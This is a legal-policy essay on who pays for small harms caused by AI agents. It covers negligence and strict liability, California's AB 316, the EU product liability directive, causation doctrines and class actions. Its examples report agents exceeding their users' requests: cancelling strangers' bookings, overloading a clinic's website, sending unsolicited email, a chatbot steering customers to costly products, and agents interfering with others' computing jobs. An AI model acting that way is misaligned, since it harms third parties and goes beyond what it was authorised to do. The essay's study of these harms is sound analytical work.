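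Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, so it does not help the stranger with the $2 fee. But repetition makes foreseeability easier to prove for small losses too. A developer may not foresee the first cancelled seat, but one with records of 10,000 cancellations can foresee the next. Yao accepts that this general foreseeability can help establish a duty, but points out that it does not show how to divide the blame between a user and a developer.

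### Must the victim prove carelessness?

Scholars disagree about whether developers should pay only when they were careless. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule. He thinks its great advantage is flexibility, since the same general duty covers a chatbot, a stolen model and an agent that a company uses only internally. It also lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. He imagines a model that makes sending email much easier, including for someone spreading malicious software. A completely general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for that misuse, and the developer might then withhold a useful tool from everyone. Insuring against misuse would also be difficult because it could take so many forms.

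Ramakrishnan concedes that existing negligence law leaves what he calls a "remedial black hole". If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a consumer, the developer usually owes nothing, because the loss is purely financial. He wants courts to borrow from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs, so that developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be illegal for a person to do.

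This might help the stranger on the coach, since a person who used a gap in a website to cancel somebody else's booking may well have broken the law. It would help less with mistakes. If the assistant had typed the wrong reservation number, the stranger would still have lost $2, but a human who made the same mistake would have committed no crime or intentional tort. Many small harms are probably like this. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty not to violate clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties, could cover more cases, depending on what courts think people are entitled to expect.

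Ramakrishnan also proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without expert testimony or any other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan developed the idea for very serious cases, including chatbots that encourage suicide. Victims in these cases can often find the evidence, but at considerable expense. Avoiding that expense would matter even more for small losses. Lior similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the software.

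Herbosch takes a fairly similar position to Ramakrishnan but relies more on product liability. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and calls for targeted changes to tort law, not an overhaul. The main change would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, making developers strictly liable for its effects. Users would be liable in negligence if they recklessly used a system whose risks they knew. A plaintiff would have to trace the cancelled seat to the training data, which is difficult because the cause might equally be the deployer's instructions or a missing permission check.

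In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme created by legislation, depending on the setting. They think a single rule for all AI would usually be unworkable, whether it treated AI as a product, treated it as a service, or gave it the sort of immunity American websites have for what their users post. They also think courts can often avoid asking what went on inside the system, because tests such as reasonable conduct and defective design do not depend on anyone's state of mind. This approach suits small harms quite well, since a $2 fee and a wrong diagnosis have little in common. But one agent may book a seat, send an email and publish a post in the same afternoon, and its developer would have to plan for several rules at once. Abraham and Sharkey leave open whether tort law can manage such variety.

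Other scholars would make strict liability the normal rule, at least for some systems. In Ramakrishnan's survey, Matthew Scherer would ordinarily apply it to AI that a specialised agency has not certified as safe, and Renee Henson would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Henson is concerned with catastrophes, and it would be odd to call a booking assistant abnormally dangerous. A better reason to apply strict liability to small harms is that the victim's claim would not depend on the error rate or the cost of safeguards. The stranger would have to prove only that the agent cancelled the seat and that this cost $2. Ramakrishnan's objection about misuse is also weaker when the agent did the damage without anyone asking it to. A legislature could make developers strictly liable for such acts and keep negligence for deliberate misuse by users.

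Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the industry's safety norms are still forming. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

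### California removes an excuse

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule, which Assembly Bill 316 added as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, covers the coach customer, the travel company and the developer alike.

LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 for the bill. Its sponsor, Maggy Krell, was concerned with more serious harms than cancelled seats. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), her office referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the statute sets no minimum loss, so it applies to small losses too. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow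 but targeted.

The statute is indeed narrow. It does not create strict liability, and the plaintiff must still prove a duty, carelessness and a legally recognised loss. Defendants keep all their other defences and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The travel company and the developer can blame each other, and both can blame the coach line. As Yao observes, the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility among them. The forbidden argument that the agent acted by itself is also fairly close to the permitted argument that nobody could have foreseen what it did. If courts accept the second argument too readily, the prohibition will achieve little, so Abungu's case for broad categories of foreseeable harm matters here too.

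Congress has done less. Ramakrishnan describes two federal proposals. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal rule based on product liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm "to users", which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. As worded, that duty would not protect the stranger who lost the seat to the customer. Neither bill appears to have become law. Axios reported in August 2026 that federal AI legislation was moving slowly and that the main AI-specific statute so far was a law on non-consensual intimate images.

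### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market stay under the old law, but a substantial update counts as a new product, so many existing agents will probably come under the new rules soon.

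The directive treats software as a product in Europe, a question that American state courts have left open. This includes AI systems that customers use through the cloud. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's software. That would probably include the travel company if the assistant carries its brand. The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially. This may exempt a program like OpenClaw, but not a commercial model that runs it.

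A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Anyone who suffers the damage can claim, even if they never used the product. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable fault in a warning. If it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, but this would be hard to use for a mistake that appears thousands of times in its own logs.

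The directive also makes proof easier:

- Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
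- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. If both the developer and the travel company are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then settle their shares between themselves. They cannot reduce what they owe by pointing to the coach line's faulty website, though they could try to in California.

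The old product liability law did not cover the first €500 of property damage. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the new directive removes this deductible. If an agent running somebody's home appliances floods the flat below and ruins a €60 rug, the neighbour now has a product liability claim. The directive also covers the destruction of personal data. If an agent deletes a stranger's holiday photographs from a shared folder, the stranger could recover the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup exists.

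The directive still doesn't cover most of the small harms in question. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, together with the financial consequences of each. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. So the stranger can't recover the $2 fee, and the person on the gym waiting list can't recover anything either. The stranger's reservation doesn't qualify as destroyed data, because it was part of the coach line's business records and the directive excludes data that anyone uses for professional purposes. An unwanted email causes none of the listed kinds of damage. Removing the €500 deductible therefore allows small property claims, but not claims for the most common kinds of scattered harm.

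Member states can't fill this gap by extending the product rules, because the directive forbids stricter or more lenient rules within its scope. They can still allow compensation for financial loss under other parts of their law, and some do so more readily than others.

National governments must also write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and Austria will almost certainly be late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until parliament passes one, Austrian victims will probably have to rely on the old law, since one private party generally cannot sue another directly under a directive.

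A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims. Herbosch describes its central idea as a presumption of causation, under which a victim who proved the defendant's fault and the harm would not have had to prove the link between them. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October 2026 the centrist parties in the Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back. A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house, but the product rules that already cover an exploding charger do not cover a cancelled seat.

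## How can causation be proved when only the total is visible?

Under strict liability, the stranger on the coach would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and academics, makes this the general rule. The defendant's conduct need not be the only cause. The stranger would have kept the seat if the assistant had not cancelled it, and also if the coach line had fixed its website, so the cancellation and the faulty website both count as causes.

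This test can fail for small harms by AI agents even when nobody disputes the total. It may be impossible to tell which customers would have lost money anyway, or whose agent did the damage. Or so many agents may have taken part that removing any one would have changed nothing.

### Which customers did the chatbot steer?

Suppose a brokerage firm sells investments through a chatbot and has a legal duty to put its customers' interests first. The chatbot steers 5,000 customers to a high-profit product, when a neutral chatbot would have steered only the 4,000 it suited. Wilf-Townsend, who devised the example, calls this a probabilistic wrong, meaning one that statistics can reveal in a group but nobody can trace to particular members. About 1,000 customers have a good claim, but none of the 5,000 can tell whether they are one of the 1,000.

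Running a customer's conversation again would not prove what caused the harm, because an agent may behave differently when it gets the same prompt twice, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A customer who got bad advice on Monday might have got good advice on Tuesday. It is also unclear which neutral chatbot to use for comparison, since two models can be equally unbiased across all customers and still treat the same person differently.

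Many reruns would be more useful than one. Suppose that in 100 reruns of one customer's conversation, the firm's chatbot recommends the product 90 times and a neutral model recommends it 10 times. The probability that the bias caused this customer's recommendation is at least 80/90, or about 89%. This method works only if the firm kept the conversation and that version of its model, and if the court accepts the neutral model as a fair comparison.

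Without evidence of this kind, the customers have only the group's statistics. A plaintiff must normally prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, which means a probability above 50%. Courts have applied this rule to toxic products, where studies may show that a chemical causes cancer without showing whose cancer it caused. If exposure multiplies the number of cases by *R*, the share of cases that it caused is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is exactly half when *R* is two. Courts have therefore generally let a jury decide the case if exposure more than doubles the risk, according to the American Law Institute's commentary.

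The commentary warns against treating a doubled risk as a rigid threshold, because facts about the individual can raise or lower the probability. A cancer patient can strengthen the case by ruling out other known causes. Similarly, a customer who had told the chatbot to find the cheapest product could rule out the innocent explanation that it recommended the costly one because it suited them. Most customers would probably have no such evidence. Without it, all 5,000 would lose, because *R* for the chatbot is 5,000/4,000, or 1.25, which gives each customer a 20% chance of having been wronged.

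In 1984 the law professor David Rosenberg proposed a different rule for mass exposure to toxic substances. Courts would award damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. If each customer loses $50 on the costly product, each of the 5,000 would receive 20% of that, or $10. The firm would pay $50,000 in total, which equals the harm it did to the 1,000 customers who were steered. The table compares the two rules as the number of steered customers grows, while the number who got the product without being steered stays at 4,000.

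| Customers sold the product | Wrongly steered | Total harm | Firm pays under "more likely than not" | Firm pays under Rosenberg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 7,900 | 3,900 | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 |
| 12,000 | 8,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |

Under the usual rule, the firm can wrongly steer nearly 4,000 customers without paying damages. Once it passes that number, it owes damages to everyone who bought the product, including the 4,000 it treated properly. Under Rosenberg's rule, the firm pays for the harm it does, so a safeguard that prevents half of the wrongful steering halves the damages.

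Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to adopt the proposal on their own authority. It gives 4,000 people money for a wrong they did not suffer and the other 1,000 only a fifth of what the firm owes them. It also conflicts with courts' understanding of a tort claim as one person's complaint about what a defendant did to that person. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021, reproduced on FindLaw), Massachusetts's highest court called it a "bedrock principle" that a defendant should not be liable for harm it did not cause.

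This objection is serious when the plaintiff has cancer, since a fifth of the damages may not cover treatment. It seems much weaker for a $50 loss. Few customers would care greatly whether they got $10 or $50, while the firm's incentive depends on the total. A more practical difficulty is that the damages depend on the estimate of 4,000. If the firm's expert persuades the court that a neutral chatbot would have steered 4,800 people to the product, the damages fall from $50,000 to $10,000.

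The statistics can also be hard to get. Wilf-Townsend's other example is a video platform whose software rejects Black creators' videos 20% more often than similar videos by others. The example is loosely based on *Newman v. Google* (2023), in which the court found it plausible in general that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race. But the court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs' allegations, after six opportunities to state their claims, came nowhere near suggesting that the algorithm had discriminated against them.

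A legislature can remove the need to prove causation by banning the practice itself. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant sued a pharmacy chain after AI software assessed the applicant's video interview, allegedly for honesty among other things. Massachusetts bans employers from requiring lie detector tests. If the software counts as one, the applicant does not have to show that a fair assessment would have led to a job. A similar law could make a firm liable to every customer who used its self-dealing chatbot. But unless the law varied the sum with the severity of the bias, a firm with a slightly biased chatbot would owe as much as one with a severely biased chatbot.

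### Whose agent was it?

Suppose instead that the coach line's records show an AI agent cancelled the seat, but not which company's agent it was. The stranger has certainly suffered a wrong but does not know whom to sue.

American courts have a rule for a small version of this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot, and held both liable when neither could. The American Law Institute's version of the rule requires the plaintiff to sue everyone who might have caused the harm and to prove that each of them acted wrongfully. Under this version, the stranger would have to find every company whose agents used the coach line's website that day and show that each had been careless.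 If 20 companies had agents there and only one company was careless, the rule would not apply.

The DES cases stretched this rule much further. DES was a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of the women who took it developed cancer many years later. By then few could find out who had made their mother's pills, since hundreds of companies had sold the drug to the same formula. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a daughter sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made her mother's pills. Over many cases, each company's payments should roughly match the harm its own pills had done.

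New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It based liability on each company's share of the national market, and a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy was liable even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother had not taken its pills. The court thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability because its pills were an unusual shape. Each company owed only its own share, so a plaintiff received less than full damages if some of the makers had gone out of business.

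*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some of the harm may appear only years later. Lior also hopes the rule would encourage companies to track the products they release. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond the drug DES. They have asked whether the products were interchangeable and whether the injury appeared long after the plaintiff used them.

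Agents from different developers don't seem interchangeable enough for market-share liability. In the shared computing experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, GPT and Qwen agents interfered with other users' jobs, but Opus 5 agents never did. Charging developers by market share would make Anthropic pay for interference its agents had not caused. Even agents built on the same model may differ, because deployers give them different instructions and permissions.

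The rule would also weaken the incentive to build safeguards. Suppose Developer A's agents perform 80% of the tasks on booking websites and wrongly cancel one seat in every 10,000 tasks. Developer B's agents perform the other 20% and wrongly cancel one in every 1,000. In a million tasks, A's agents cancel 80 seats and B's cancel 200. At $2 a seat, the harm is $560. A pays 80% of this, or $448, although its agents caused only $160 of it. If B halves its error rate, it prevents $200 of harm but saves only $40 in damages, because its market share is 20%. DES did not raise this problem because no company could have made its pills safer without changing the drug.

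A court could correct for this by weighting each developer's share by its agents' error rate in tests. *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), another DES case, offers some precedent, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court let juries look beyond sales to matters such as whether a company had tested the drug and warned of its dangers. But a test would have to resemble what the agents did on the coach line's website, and an agent's error rate may change with every update.

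The closest match to DES would be a single downloadable model that many firms run with the same settings. If the stranger can show that this model cancelled the seat but not which firm was running it, the firms' products are interchangeable. Even then, California's version of the rule looks better than New York's. California would let a firm avoid liability by proving that its agents were not on the website, which would give firms a reason to keep good records, whereas New York would not.

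### A thousand agents at nine o'clock

As an example of accumulated harm, suppose a clinic releases its appointments at nine o'clock each morning on a booking website that can handle 700 requests a minute. One morning, 1,000 agents each send one request for a different patient in the first minute. The website fails, and the clinic spends $5,000 on extra staff to take bookings by phone.

If any one agent had not sent its request, the website would still have received the other 999 and failed. Each user can therefore truthfully say the loss would have happened anyway. If that were a complete defence, the clinic would recover nothing.

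Courts have faced a simpler form of this problem in fire cases. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone, neither is a but-for cause. Section 27 of the Restatement treats both as causes. Sebok (2024) traces this position to *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case about a railway fire. The clinic's case is harder because no single request could have crashed the website.

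A comment on section 27 extends the rule to such cases. *Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand 2019) describes the comment's example, in which seven polluters each discharge one unit of pollution and five units are enough to cause the injury. Removing any one polluter leaves six units, so none is a but-for cause. But each is a necessary member of a group of five that would have been sufficient. Philosophers and lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and *A New Causal Pathway for Recovery in Climate Change Litigation?* proposes using it for emitters' shares of climate damage. At the clinic, any 701 requests would have crashed the website, and each agent's request belongs to many such groups, so all 1,000 are causes.

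Not every court would accept this. Weigand objects that few cases support the comment and that it goes beyond the wording of section 27, which covers acts that would each have caused the harm alone. The jury instruction that the Massachusetts court approved in *Doull* also requires each cause to be sufficient without the other, and a single request is not sufficient. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, reported that the American Law Institute was under pressure to drop its approach to multiple sufficient causes. The centre thought the approach might help people who caught COVID-19 but could not show who infected them.

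If the clinic proves causation, section 36 of the Restatement may still defeat its claim. Under this section, a careless person is not liable for harm if their conduct was "only a trivial contribution" to a group of causes that section 27 covers. Each agent sent a thousandth of the requests, so if one user's contribution is trivial, every user's is.

The exception applies only when the harm would have happened without the contribution. Weigand cites an illustration in which someone carelessly releases a little water into a stream already swollen by spring rain. If the stream would not have flooded without that water, the person is liable, however little it was. Similarly, if the clinic had received exactly 701 requests, each would have been a but-for cause and no user could have relied on section 36. When there are 1,000, perhaps every user can, so a worse overload gives each contributor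 a better defence, which is hard to justify.

The clinic could reasonably reply that the exception is meant for a contribution that, in the words of the official comments, "pales by comparison" with the others. One request pales only when compared with the other 999 combined, not with any single one of them. The section gives no percentage and does not make clear which comparison matters.

It would be better for the clinic to sue the developers. Sending one request at nine o'clock is not careless anyway, so the users would probably win whatever the court thought about causation. Suppose four developers made the agents:

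- Developer A's agents sent 400 of the requests. If A had designed them to spread their requests evenly over five minutes, they would have sent only 80 in the first minute. The website would then have received 680 requests and coped. A's design is a but-for cause, so section 36 does not apply to it.
- Developers B, C and D account for 250, 200 and 150 requests. The same design change by any one of them would have left at least 800 requests, too many for the website. None of them is a but-for cause, and the clinic would need the seven-polluters comment to reach them. But a court is unlikely to call 15% of the requests trivial.

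The clinic would still have to show that each developer was careless to leave out such a rule. As with the cancelled seats, a court would judge the design decision, which in this case led to hundreds of requests.

A court must then divide the $5,000. Sebok explains in *Damages* that when two wrongful causes were each sufficient to cause the harm, a newer part of the Restatement makes both defendants liable for all or part of the damages. Dividing by number of requests would be simple here, and A would pay $2,000, B $1,250, C $1,000 and D $750. The US Supreme Court accepted something similar in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about compensation for a woman whose childhood abuse appeared in images that thousands of people had possessed. No single possessor's conduct was necessary for her losses, but the Court still required the defendant to pay an amount that reflected his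 relative role, rather than all of her losses or nothing. But the Court was interpreting a compensation statute, so the decision does not bind courts in ordinary tort cases.

Asbestos litigation suggests that courts may be less generous to plaintiffs. In *Drywall Mud and Muddy Doctrine*, Gold examines the case of Timothy Bostic, who died at 40 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He had been exposed to asbestos through his father's work clothes, two summers in a glass factory, car repairs and home renovation, among other sources. His family sued 40 defendants, but only Georgia-Pacific, which had made a drywall compound he used as a child, remained at trial. A jury assigned the company 75% of the liability, and the trial court awarded the family nearly $12 million in all. In 2014 the Texas Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the family should get nothing.

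The Texas court required reliable proof that exposure to Georgia-Pacific's product had more than doubled Bostic's risk. Gold argues that the decision contradicts the basic principle that one wrongdoer's act can cause harm by combining with the acts of others. The criticism is persuasive because if 1,000 sources contribute equally to a risk, none of them can double it, so a doubling rule would excuse them all. Earlier courts had mostly let asbestos workers recover from several manufacturers even though no method could show whose fibres had started the cancer.

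### When no single victim matters

The clinic was one victim of many agents. A single defendant can also do something to many people where no individual's part in it makes a difference. Wilf-Townsend calls this an aggregate wrong, meaning conduct that wrongs no one individually but does wrong many people taken together.

In Wilf-Townsend's example, a company trains a language model on books by a group of minor authors, each of whom has written one unsuccessful book. A court finds that this was unlawful. The authors claim unjust enrichment, which lets a plaintiff recover the profit that a defendant made from wronging them. The company shows that leaving out any one author's book would not have changed the model or its revenue. The authors show that without any of their books, the model would not have been good enough to sell. Considered one at a time, the authors are owed nothing, even though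 the company's entire profit depended on their books.

In the brokerage example, about 1,000 customers had valid claims but nobody could identify them. Perfect information would not help the authors here, because none of them has a valid claim for the profit. American law has no general doctrine that lets a group win when none of its members could win alone. Wilf-Townsend suggests that courts might create one for unjust enrichment, which has always been a flexible remedy, or that legislatures could. Privacy may raise the same problem, since one person's data may reveal very little until a company combines it with everybody else's.

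Any such doctrine would need a rule about who belongs in the group. Suppose 100,000 authors each wrote one of the books, and the model would be worth selling with any 60,000 of those books. If 30,000 authors sue, the company can reply that the other 70,000 books would have been enough, so it owes nothing. If 50,000 sue, the remaining 50,000 books are too few, and the group can claim the whole profit. The other 50,000 authors could then sue and claim the whole profit again. A sensible court would consider all 100,000 books together and give each author an equal share, whoever sued. With a profit of $10 million, that would be $100 each.

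An AI agent could send a million polite, unsolicited emails. Each takes perhaps ten seconds to read and delete, and it would be odd to say that the sender had wronged any one recipient. Together, they take up nearly 2,800 hours. If courts treat the emails as one act, they can weigh a substantial harm against the cost of preventing it, but if they treat each email separately, no recipient has grounds to sue.

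### What logs and identifiers could prove

Better records would completely solve some of these problems but barely help with others. The two most important kinds are action logs and agent identifiers. An action log records what an agent did and when, and what instructions and information it had at the time. An agent identifier is a label that the agent presents to outside services, like a car's number plate. It need not reveal the user's name to everyone, as long as a court can find out who was responsible.

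Identifiers would help most when nobody knows whose agent did the damage. If the coach line had recorded one with each cancellation, the stranger would not need *Summers* or market-share liability. Identifiers would not help if an agent acted through its user's own browser and account without presenting one, because the agent would look like a person. Someone who wanted to cause trouble could also remove or forge an identifier, so a service would need a way to check it.

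At the clinic, no record could make one request among 1,000 a but-for cause. But identifiers would show that 400 requests came from Developer A's agents, and that makes A liable. Logs could show whether the agents followed a rule for spreading their requests. The logs might have to cover several companies, because in the systems that Gabison and Xian describe, one agent may divide a task among teams of others, and the companies offering agents often get their models from someone else. If each company logs only its own part, nobody may be able to reconstruct how a mistake happened.

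Logs help least with the brokerage customers, because they record what the chatbot recommended but not what a neutral one would have recommended. They do make reruns possible, and they would let the court count the recommendations accurately. To apply Rosenberg's rule, the court would need only that count and the baseline.

A defendant may have kept no logs. An injured stranger normally has the burden of proof, so a missing log helps the company that failed to keep it. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but a company that never recorded anything has usually destroyed nothing. The rule from *Summers* doesn't fit well either, because it concerns uncertainty about which wrongdoer caused the harm, not poor records. Europe's new presumption against defendants that fail to disclose evidence may not help, because the duty to disclose covers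 only evidence at their disposal.

The better rule would put the burden of proof on the business that could have kept the record most cheaply, usually the deployer or the developer. If a record cost a hundredth of a cent per task, the hypothetical agent service with 1.2 billion tasks a year would spend $120,000 a year on records. A stranger couldn't create the same evidence at any price. Individuals like Andrew, who ran an agent for his own gym bookings, should probably be exempt, since they are poorly placed to design a logging system.

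The stranger should still have to prove first that an agent rather than a person cancelled the seat, and that the defendant's agents were using the website at the time. Otherwise anyone whose booking disappeared could sue every AI company and wait for one to find its records incomplete. With only $2 at stake, a company would rather pay than investigate, whether or not its agent was responsible.

A court hearing many claims together could decide them as a group. Suppose the coach line's records show that unidentified agents wrongly cancelled 10,000 seats, and other evidence suggests that one deployer's agents made between 10% and 30% of those cancellations. If that deployer kept no logs, the court could assume 30% and order it to pay $6,000 for 3,000 seats. The deployer would pay $2,000 if its logs showed that the true figure was 10%.

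## Can a class action carry claims worth a few dollars each?

In a class action, a few people sue for everyone in the same position, so they can all share the same lawyers and experts. If each of the invented agent service's 12 million incidents a year costs a different person $2, no victim would pay $1 million alone for an expert study of the agent's software. But the study would cost only about 4% of their combined loss of $24 million.

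In the United States, a judge must first certify the class, and this decision often decides the outcome. If the judge refuses, the claims are usually too small to pursue individually, and if the judge agrees, the defendant could owe so much that it has a strong reason to settle.

### What the judge has to find

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for class actions in federal court, where most of those for more than $5 million end up. The class must be too large for its members to sue together by name, and they must share at least one question of law or fact. The people who bring the case must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent it adequately.

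A class that seeks damages must meet two more conditions. The common questions must predominate over the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the other ways of resolving the dispute. The second condition is fairly easy to meet for very small claims because, as Judge Richard Posner noted in a 2004 case, hardly anyone would sue individually over $30.

Predominance is harder to establish. Suppose the booking assistant cancels strangers' coach seats and the strangers sue the model's developer. They all need to prove that the developer was careless to release a model that could cancel other people's reservations, and the same documents and experts would prove it for everyone. But each stranger must also show a loss. The coach line's payment records can quickly show a $2 rebooking fee, but if the strangers claim for the inconvenience of arriving late, the court may have to hear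 from them one at a time. *TransUnion* adds another individual question, because every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court.

After certification, class members must get the best practicable notice, including individual notice to everyone the parties can identify with reasonable effort. Members can then opt out and keep the right to sue on their own. Anyone who does nothing stays in the class and is bound by the result.

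Notifying class members can be expensive. In *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974), an investor with $70 at stake sued over the fees on small share trades, on behalf of about six million people. Writing to the 2.25 million he could easily identify would have cost $225,000, and the Supreme Court held that he had to pay. Email is much cheaper, and the rule has expressly allowed it since 2018, but somebody still needs the addresses. An agent's developer may not know whose seat the agent took. In Andrew's case, only the gym or its software company could have identified the stranger.

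### One program or millions of conversations?

Wilf-Townsend expects AI to affect class certification in two opposite ways. Claims become more alike when one system replaces many human decision-makers (the homogenising effect) and less alike when a personalised system replaces a uniform practice (the differentiating effect).

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) shows that a class action can fail when many different people made the decisions at issue. About 1.5 million women claimed that Wal-Mart, which left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers, had paid and promoted them less than men. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the women had not shown a common question, because nothing connected the reasons for millions of separate decisions. If one program had made those decisions, a single test of it for bias would have been relevant to all the women's claims. The Court accepted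 that applicants who had all taken the same biased test could form a class.

Wilf-Townsend uses the brokerage firm again to illustrate the differentiating effect. If the firm describes its products on a web page, every customer reads the same words, and a court can decide once whether they are misleading. If a chatbot describes them, each customer has a different conversation and may get different advice. But human advisers also say different things to different customers, Wilf-Townsend notes, so replacing them with a chatbot may not make a class action any harder.

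This effect should matter less for strangers than for an agent's users, because most strangers lose a seat or receive an email without ever having a conversation with the agent. The AI Village's thank-you notes were all worded differently, which would matter if recipients complained of false statements in them, but much less if they complained only that the emails were unsolicited.

Whether a class action can proceed also depends on the choice of defendant and legal theory. Wilf-Townsend compares two copyright claims against the developer of a language model. If the claim is that the developer copied protected books to train the model, the main individual question is whether a given book was in the training data, which a search may answer. If the claim is that the model's outputs copied the books, a court might have to compare each output with each book and ask whether the user deliberately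 provoked the copying.

The same is true of the cancelled seats. A vicarious liability claim against the travel company may require the court to examine what each customer asked for and what the assistant saw on the website, while a negligence claim against the developer concerns one design decision. Causation could still differ between class members, because the hypothetical safeguard would prevent only 80% of the harm. But without better evidence, each victim can show an 80% chance that the safeguard would have prevented their harm, which satisfies the "more likely than not" rule. A court that thought it unfair to charge the developer for the other 20% could reduce everyone's damages by 20%, as under Rosenberg's proposal.

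Software may also help sort the members of a class. In another of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a company sells a carelessly designed program that screens people for cancer. Instead of paying a doctor to review every patient's data, the patients' lawyers could run the data through a properly designed program and see which diagnoses change. Courts may resist, since the majority in *Dukes* rejected a plan to decide a sample of claims and extrapolate from the results, calling it "Trial by Formula." Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, the Supreme Court allowed statistical evidence in a class action by workers who could each have relied on the same evidence in an individual suit. Results from the properly designed screening program would probably meet that standard.

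Differences in state negligence law are a long-standing obstacle to a nationwide tort class. In *Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996), a federal appeals court decertified a nationwide class of smokers partly because the trial judge had not considered how these differences would affect predominance. States also differ on when a victim can recover for purely financial loss, such as the $2 fee. A class limited to one state, or to a few with similar law, would avoid most of this difficulty but leave out victims in other states.

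### Renters against RealPage

Two large American cases show how courts are handling class actions over algorithms, although both concern software that advises businesses rather than AI agents that act without approval.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters allege that competing landlords used it to drive up rents instead of setting them independently. The law firm Freshfields describes the theory as a "hub-and-spoke conspiracy", with RealPage as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. ProPublica investigated the software in 2022 and reported legal experts' concern that it could lead to cartel-like behaviour. The lawsuits began late that year.

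Before the software, landlords kept their own records and telephoned competitors to compare prices, so it is a good example of the homogenising effect. The defendants said RealPage only made recommendations, which each landlord could reject. The renters said RealPage policed compliance, which made the recommendations orders in practice. This dispute affects certification as well as liability. If thousands of managers made up their own minds, the case looks like *Dukes*, but if they followed the software, the renters have much more in common.

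The landlords began to settle before any trial. In October 2025, Greystar and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, and to stop giving RealPage nonpublic information (Rico, 2025). Four state attorneys general called the deals "weak", according to the legal news service Law360. A second group of landlords then settled for larger sums, including $56 million from Equity Residential and $53 million each from Camden and Mid-America (Multifamily Dive).

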